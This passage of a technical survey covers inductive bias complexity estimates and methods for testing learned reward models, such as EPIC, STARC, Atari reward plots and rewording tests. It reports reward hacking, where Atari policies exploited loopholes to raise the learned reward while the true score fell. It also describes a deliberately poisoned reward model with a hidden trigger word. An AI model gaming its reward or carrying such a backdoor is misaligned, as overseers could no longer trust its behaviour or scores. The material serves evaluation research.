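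A trillion parameters of 16 bits each hold only $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, yet far smaller networks classify MNIST digits almost perfectly. The inductive bias complexity figures are so large because the set of hypotheses is so broad, and choosing a neural network supplies most of the required bits. Similarly, in the ranking example with ten features, requiring the comparisons to follow a ranking takes one sentence to state but removes more than a million bits. Inductive bias complexity is therefore not the length of the shortest instruction that would give a learner a suitable bias.

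The paper's other test cases also show how much the required inductive bias depends on the set of hypotheses. If the set is held fixed, the requirement is the same whether the target is ImageNet's labels, a random function from the set, or zero everywhere. But when the target is zero everywhere, the usual rule for choosing the set gives only one hypothesis, so the requirement drops to 0 bits.

### Estimating the quantity by sampling

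In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) replaced the bound with a direct estimate and made the distribution over hypotheses an explicit choice. They draw many hypotheses fitted to the same training data and measure each one's error on test data. Usually none reaches the target error, so they fit a smooth curve to the observed errors and use it to estimate the probability of an error below the target. The curve is a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution with three adjustable parameters. They chose it because squared error has this general type of distribution when the hypotheses are normally distributed around the training data.

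The experiments used two sets of hypotheses. The first was a broad family of smooth functions defined by a kernel (a formula for how similar two inputs are), sampled 100,000 times. The second was 100 neural networks, each with nine hidden layers, trained from different random starting weights. The tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10, balancing an inverted pendulum, and Omniglot, in which a system sees one example each of five handwritten characters and has to classify a new image.

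| Task | Upper bound from 2023 (bits) | Kernel functions (bits) | Neural networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | $4.4\times10^{9}$ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $3.4\times10^{32}$ | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | $1.8\times10^{145}$ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The estimates are far below the bounds. The tasks rank in the same order as in the 2023 paper, with higher-dimensional inputs requiring more inductive bias, but the table doesn't support exponential growth with dimension. CIFAR-10 has nearly twice the intrinsic dimension of MNIST and a bound $10^{16}$ times as large, but its kernel estimate is only 4% higher. This doesn't refute the bound, because the two papers use different sets of hypotheses.

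The difference between the last two columns roughly measures the bias that ordinary networks contribute. They supply most of the bias that MNIST requires but a much smaller share of what Omniglot requires. The researchers attribute this to ordinary networks having no built-in assumption that the answer depends on comparing the new image with the examples.

The extrapolation is the weak point. An estimate of 37.6 bits corresponds to one network in 200 billion, and 327 bits to one in $10^{98}$, but the researchers trained only 100. So far beyond the data, small inaccuracies in the fitted curve matter a great deal. For example, if the errors of 100 networks are normally distributed and the target lies seven standard deviations below the average, the estimate is 39.5 bits. The standard deviation calculated from a sample of 100 is typically off by about 7%, which alone could move the estimate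 to 35 or 45 bits.

Boopathy and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but the bound includes the largest mismatch between the true distribution and the curve, even in the tail that no sample reaches. Its sampling term shrinks as $1/n$ for $n$ sampled hypotheses, which seems to be a slip, since the inequality used in the proof gives $1/\sqrt n$. The theory covers only squared error, and to compare published models the researchers used one minus the accuracy as the squared error. They also stopped the kernel calculation early, so those functions may not fit the training data exactly.

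Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, rather than extrapolating from a handful of samples. The algorithm moves through the weight settings and steers away from combinations it has already visited often, and the amount of steering needed gives the estimate. They applied it to small networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. Among networks of the simplest design that fit 30 MNIST training images, the typical one classified 28.5% of test images correctly, compared with 58.7% for those found by gradient descent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

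Gradient descent therefore doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit. A requirement of 12.7 bits means that training fails 6,434 times out of 6,435 only if the distribution over hypotheses is the one that training produces. The Wang–Landau count is also slow, taking up to 645 hours for 600 images, and it covered only a window of ten percentage points of test accuracy. With 30 images, gradient descent's results lay well outside that window.

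Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that random starting weights for the language model Pythia 31M would have a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of information. The calculation doesn't use a specified target, so it can't show how much of that information concerns the intended objective.

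### What it would take for preference data

Nobody appears to have calculated inductive bias complexity for preference data. The main obstacle is that nobody can write down the intended objective. As Pakman and colleagues point out, whether a network generalizes well depends on more than the training set. For a reward model, it also depends on that objective.

A stronger reward model could stand in for the intended objective, as in the tests by Pukdee and colleagues. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues provides most of what this would require, because their gold reward model has already scored many responses to prompts that the smaller models had not seen. Someone could train a few hundred small reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds and record how far each departs from the gold scores. This would measure how hard it is to agree with the gold model, and any bias that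 the gold model shares with human raters would count as part of the objective.

A developer with target scores can measure a reward model's error directly. The complexity figure would help the developer decide what to do about that error. If the task required 3 bits beyond the preference pairs, about one trained model in eight would be good enough, and the developer could train a few dozen and check each against verified answers. If it required 40 bits, about one in a trillion would be good enough, and the developer would need different data or a different learner.

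The calculation would also need a new measure of error. It could use squared error after centring each prompt's scores, as Lee and colleagues did for average error, or it could count wrongly ranked pairs, though the chi-squared curve has no justification for that measure. Hypotheses also should not have to fit the training data perfectly. When Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy raters, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, so a reward model that fitted every label would have learned a lot of noise. The definition allows some training error, but Boopathy and colleagues only sketch how to extend their bound to that case.

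Sampling large reward models takes a lot of computation, but a method that needs less exists for small ones. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train a network briefly, find the main directions in which its weights moved, and keep a probability distribution over positions along those directions, which they update after each comparison. They can draw any number of reward models from this distribution, and they use the draws to pick the most informative next comparison in simulated control tasks. The same draws could be used to estimate complexity, but they all lie along a few directions, so the estimate would provide little information about reward models outside that narrow family.

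The 2023 bound needs the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, which is hard to estimate for text. The usual method estimates it from how quickly distance grows between a point's nearest neighbour and the next nearest. In two dimensions the fifth-nearest neighbour is typically more than twice as far away as the nearest, but in 48 dimensions it is only about 4% farther, so small errors in the distances change the estimate considerably. Text also has no natural distance, so one has to convert each response into a list of numbers with a language model, and the estimate then depends on that model as well as on the text.

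In the closest experiment on preference data, Dong and colleagues varied the number of dimensions used to represent each response. But they measured loss, not the share of reward models fitting the data that also generalize.

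## Testing a learned reward function against the intended one

Developers need to measure how far a learned reward is from the intended one to estimate inductive bias complexity, or to decide whether a reward model is good enough. In games and simulations, they know the intended reward and can measure the difference directly. For language models, they usually don't know it, and each available test detects only some kinds of mismatch.

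### Why raw error misleads

The average difference between the two rewards is an unreliable measure of how well they match, because rewards with very different values can still rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ again discounts later steps. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting situation, which no policy can change.

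Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, A and B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. The intended reward is 1 for every step that ends in B. The table compares this reward with a shaped version ($\gamma=0.9$, $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=10$) and a reversed one.

| Move | Intended reward | Shaped reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | −1 |
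| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A robot that maximizes the shaped reward goes to B and stays there, as intended, while one that maximizes the reversed reward avoids B. Yet the root-mean-square difference from the intended reward is 6.7 for the shaped reward and 1.4 for the reversed one.

When a reward model scores complete replies, adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. This is the single-step case of potential shaping, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes the constant.

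### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale and doesn't require training a policy. It starts by *canonicalizing* each reward, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

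The user chooses distributions of situations and actions, and $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent draws from them. The added terms are the average reward for leaving $s'$, the average reward for leaving $s$, and an overall average. Shaping $R$ changes these averages by exactly enough to cancel the change in $R(s,a,s')$. In the two-room example, both the intended and the shaped reward become 0.5 for ending in B and −0.5 for ending in A.

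EPIC then draws moves from a *coverage distribution*, also chosen by the user, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalized rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so this both normalizes the rewards and compares them. The distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The same method applies to the toy example of correct and long answers. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the covered responses is split equally between correct short ones and incorrect long ones, and the rest are split equally between correct long ones and incorrect short ones. The correlation between the rewards $C$ (correctness) and $L$ (length) is then $1-2\varepsilon$, and the distance is $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If all four kinds are equally common, the distance is 0.71. If the coverage distribution matches the training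 data, the distance is 0, and EPIC does not distinguish a reward for length from a reward for correctness.

The theoretical guarantee depends on coverage in the same way. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using $\pi_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D(R_A,R_B),$$

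where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of $R_A$, and $K$ is the largest factor by which either policy makes some move more often than the coverage distribution does. If the coverage distribution gives a reply a probability of 0.1% and the optimized policy always writes it, $K$ is at least 1,000.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tested EPIC in a maze where a simulated point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The coverage distribution came from a random policy, an expert policy, or a mixture of the two. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one and the average return of new policies trained on it. Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.2.

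| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | Return of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance correctly separated the good learned reward from the bad one under all three distributions. The policy trained together with the bad reward had done well (−5.4), so judging the reward by that policy would have been misleading, as in the HalfCheetah experiment. Another reward, "Mirage", was designed to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant place, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Neither the random policy nor the expert one went there often, so under either distribution the distance rated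 Mirage closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences, and the flaw showed up only under the mixture.

Broad coverage is much harder to achieve for text than for a small maze, where a mixture of two policies can reach most of the space. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of *plausible* moves, because very broad distributions put probability on moves that never happen. Replies sampled from existing systems are plausible but may not include what an optimized policy will write. Uniformly random strings of tokens are almost all gibberish, so errors on readable replies would barely affect the distance. To choose a better distribution, an evaluator needs some idea of what the optimized policy will write, which is close to what the test was supposed to find out.

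### STARC and DARD

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees for a given environment. Their canonicalization removes shaping and also a second kind of harmless difference. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for the outcomes are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 0, because only the expected reward matters. One way to canonicalize is to fix any policy $\pi$, let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total reward it expects from situation $s$, and compute

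$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the situations that action $a$ really leads to. They then normalize $c(R)$ by dividing it by its size, and measure the distance $d$ between the two results. Geometrically, this roughly measures the angle between the two rewards after discarding every direction that can't affect the choice of policy.

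Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the total expected reward under $R_1$ and $R_2$. For every STARC distance there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

A matching lower bound guarantees that if the distance is large, some pair of policies has a large regret. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. EPIC has neither property in this form. Its bound contains the overall size of the reward, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same, and it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies alike. (EPIC aims to work for any environment, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound in all of them.)

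In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed another distance, DARD. It canonicalizes rewards using moves that the environment allows, which should make it more precise than EPIC when those moves are known. Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no regret bound and that impossible moves can still influence it. In their counterexample, the environment always cycles through three states in a fixed order, and two rewards differ only on moves that never occur. The two rewards rank all policies the same way, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

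One experiment compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version that uses the same norm. Replacing that norm with one based on absolute differences raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonicalization, an unsuitable norm lowered the correlation to 0.052.

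Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 2, from samples in a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the true one, whose real distance is 0. It was 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward, whose real distance is 2. The order is right, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which always increases the estimated distance because the estimate sums absolute values. The arm's state has 11 dimensions, far fewer than a piece of text.

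Neither distance depends on the scale of a reward. This is appropriate when the policy simply maximizes the reward, but under a KL penalty, two reward models at distance 0 can produce different policies at the same $\beta$.

### Learned and true scores in nine Atari games

A simpler check is to plot the learned reward against the true one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) did this for nine games, using reward models trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program with access to the game score supplied the labels, and in the others human contractors did. The paper plotted the sums of both rewards over 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put all points on a straight line.

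With the program's labels, the learned reward was reasonably well aligned in most games, especially over the longer stretches. With human labels, it failed in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game score doesn't, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. We can't tell from the plot whether the contractors' labels or the game score better represents what people want from a player.

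Close agreement between the learned and true rewards in a plot did not guarantee that the learned reward was safe to optimize. Leike and colleagues list Hero among the well-aligned games, but when Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model for Hero and trained a new policy on it, the policy did much worse than the original one. The same happened in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose while the true score fell, because the policies had found loopholes. The plots showed only the play of an already trained policy, so they didn't include the behaviour that exploited the loopholes. As in the error-regret mismatch, good agreement on one distribution of behaviour did not limit how badly a policy could do outside it.

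### Accuracy on preferences from another source

When the intended reward function is unknown, developers can test a reward model on preference pairs from a source it wasn't trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does this with three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the original labels of one helpfulness data set.

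| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The first model has the highest accuracy of the three on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3 but the lowest on Anthropic Helpful. When a model with 1 billion parameters supplied the training labels instead, the first model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell to 54.4%, close to guessing. Across all 24 tests on a data set other than the training one, models trained on the original labels scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on data from the same source as the test. Training on the 1-billion-parameter model's labels lowered the average by a further 1.2 points.

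The test can also detect the effect of a change in inductive bias. A penalty for moving the network's representations away from the base model's cut the additional loss from 1.2 points to 0.2 and raised the 54.4% figure to 61.2%.

Testing a reward model on preference data from a new source can reveal that it relies on features specific to its training source, but accuracy can also fall for other reasons. The preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's evaluations, while people labeled the other two datasets. The sources may therefore reflect different objectives, and the reward model could match one but not another.

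The test also misses any spurious feature that the sources share. In all three helpfulness data sets, the preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response would score about the same on each, and someone looking only for a drop in accuracy would conclude that it transfers perfectly.

### Edits that keep the meaning

A reward model should not change its preference when someone rewords the responses without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests four reward models on 2,312 pairs about harmlessness. For each model, it uses only the pairs the model initially ranks correctly and measures how many of these rankings an edit can reverse. One type of edit rewords both responses, and another adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The last column of the table shows accuracy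 on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Initial accuracy | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added phrases | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 87.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 83.0% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 27.8% |
| Deliberately poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 41.8% |

After rewording, the Llama-based Skywork model would rank only about 37% of all pairs correctly. These rates are for edits found by search, so random rewording would reverse far fewer rankings. The higher rates are still relevant because a policy under optimization also searches for wording that scores highly. The added phrases are weaker evidence of a fault, because a person might also hesitate over a response containing a statement that it is possibly harmful.

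The paper traces the reversals to features inside the network with a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses a network's internal representation as a long list of mostly inactive features. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier that read these features was 94.6% accurate at telling the original pairs from reworded pairs that the model had misranked, compared with 50.9% for a classifier that read the raw representation. A small correction trained on the same features restored the right ranking for 81% of the pairs reversed by added phrases but only 21% of those reversed by rewording.

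Rewording a response can show whether a reward model's score depends on wording, and it requires no new human labels as long as the meaning stays the same. It can't detect errors that persist across rewordings, so a reward model that favours flattery in any wording would pass, as would one that consistently prefers incorrect answers.

### Opinion surveys

Surveys offer a reference that doesn't come from preference pairs. An evaluator can present a survey question as a prompt, score each answer option as a reply, and convert the scores into shares by dividing each option's $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, by the sum over all options. Suppose 60% of respondents answer yes, 30% no and 10% unsure, and the reward model scores these answers 2, 1 and 0. The scores convert to 67%, 24% and 9%, which is close to the survey result. Repeating this for different groups of respondents shows whose opinions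 the scores match best.

A 2025 test of this kind compared a reward model with EloEverything's rankings and found that the model and the site's visitors would agree on about 65% of random pairs.

Surveys can reveal that a reward model favors one group's views, even when all reward models share that bias. But designers may not want the model to match survey answers. On a contested question, they might prefer a balanced reply to any of the options, and on a factual question, the most popular answer may be wrong. Surveys could also miss a reward model's preference for long replies over correct ones, because survey options are short and don't vary in quality.

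### Disagreement among models that fit equally well

Developers can also train several reward models that fit the data equally well and look for responses on which the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar held-out accuracy often picked different best responses.

Disagreement between reward models gives a lower bound on their error without any labels. If two models rank a pair differently and the intended objective isn't indifferent, one of them must be wrong. Two models that disagree on 22% of pairs, as the reward models in the EloEverything comparison would, therefore have an average error rate of at least 11% across all the pairs compared. Similarly, if two learned rewards are an EPIC or STARC distance $d$ apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is $d/2$ or more from the intended reward.

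Agreement between reward models gives no upper bound on their error. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that are close together, and argue that larger groups are more likely to be right because several methods reached a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods have different inductive biases, but reward models that share a base model, a loss or a data set can all make the same mistake, as the analysis of ensembles showed. Varying only the random seed tests the smallest part of the inductive bias, so a better test would also vary the base model, the architecture and the loss.

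Disagreement could also help developers choose which pairs to label. Leike and colleagues hoped that good uncertainty estimates would direct feedback to the most informative situations, but warned that existing techniques were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In the Atari experiments, choosing clips by an ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed reward model updates. That result is about how quickly a policy learns, so disagreement might still be useful for finding errors.

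### Benchmarks

Public benchmarks are the most common test. RewardBench 2 covers instruction following, factuality, mathematics, safety, focus and the handling of ties. Most of its prompts come with one good response and three worse ones, so a random choice is right about 25% of the time. The Skywork models in the table score well above that, at 87.0% and 83.0%, while Beaver, which its developers trained for safety, scores only slightly above it, at 27.8%. All four models predate 2026, so these scores may not represent the newest reward models.

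A benchmark can show that a reward model lacks an ability, such as recognizing correct mathematics, but it's a poor test of how the model behaves on responses outside the benchmark. The Llama-based Skywork model has the highest score in the table, yet rewording could reverse two in five of its correct rankings. In the poisoned model, a hidden trigger word in the prompt reverses 92.5% of the correct rankings about harmlessness, which a benchmark without the word can't detect. Benchmarks also usually count only whether the right response scores highest, so they don't measure how much higher a policy could score with a response that isn't in the benchmark.

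### A test for correct and long answers

A developer can combine these ideas in a direct test on the toy example. The developer first writes down rival rewards that fit the raters' labels, here $C$, $L$ and $C+L$, and scales each so that it predicts the raters' choice with 95% probability. The developer then finds the comparisons on which the rewards' predictions differ.

| Comparison, with the response whose predicted win rate is shown first | $C$ | $L$ | $C+L$ |
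|---|---|---|---|
| Correct long vs. incorrect short (training) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct short vs. incorrect long | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Correct long vs. correct short | 50% | 95% | 81% |
| Incorrect long vs. incorrect short | 50% | 95% | 81% |
| Correct long vs. incorrect long | 95% | 50% | 81% |
| Correct short vs. incorrect short | 95% | 50% | 81% |

The second row separates all three rivals, so the developer should label that comparison first. If people choose the correct short response 95% of the time, about nine labels are enough on average to make $C$ a hundred times more likely than $C+L$.

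A developer could construct these responses by shortening correct long answers and padding incorrect short ones, much as Fein and colleagues padded solutions to mathematics problems. But if one language model rewrites only the responses whose length changes, its style will also distinguish them from the rest. The developer can avoid this by having the model rewrite every response, including those whose length stays the same.

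The labels should come from people who have time to check the answers. Hurried raters with a strong bias towards length would choose a long incorrect answer over a short correct one, and the test would favour models that reward length. If the designers' objective differs from the raters' tastes, the designers also have to decide whether length should count when two answers are equally correct.

The developer then scores the same pairs with the trained reward model and compares its choices with the labels row by row. An overall average would hide errors in the other rows if most pairs came from rows where the reward model does well. Pairs that reveal an error can go into the training data, but the developer then needs new pairs for the next test.

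Suppose $k$ irrelevant features all coincide with correctness in the training pairs. Even if each rival reward just counts the features in some subset, there are $2^{k+1}-1$ rivals, which is 3 for one irrelevant feature, 2,047 for ten, and about $2.5\times10^{30}$ for a hundred. If the features contribute to the score independently, the developer can vary one feature at a time instead of testing every rival. But features can interact, as length would if it raised the score of a medical answer and lowered that of a joke. The number of combinations to test then doubles with each added feature.

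The more basic obstacle is that the list contains only features somebody has thought of. Real responses vary in ways nobody has named, and a reward model may depend on any of them. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning implies that labels eliminating every rival on the list don't eliminate the unlisted ones.

Some methods can find rival objectives that no one has named in advance. Exhaustive token search finds them for one-word answers. For longer answers, researchers can train a policy on the reward model, and the policy will move towards whatever the model scores too highly, as the Atari policies did. People can then read the policy's replies, describe what they have in common, and add that feature to the list of rivals.

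Developers can check a random sample of the policy's replies without listing possible errors in advance. If the reward model overrates no bad answers in a sample of 300, the true rate of such errors for that policy is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This result applies only to that policy, on those prompts and at that strength of optimization, so a developer who trains the policy further has to draw a new sample.
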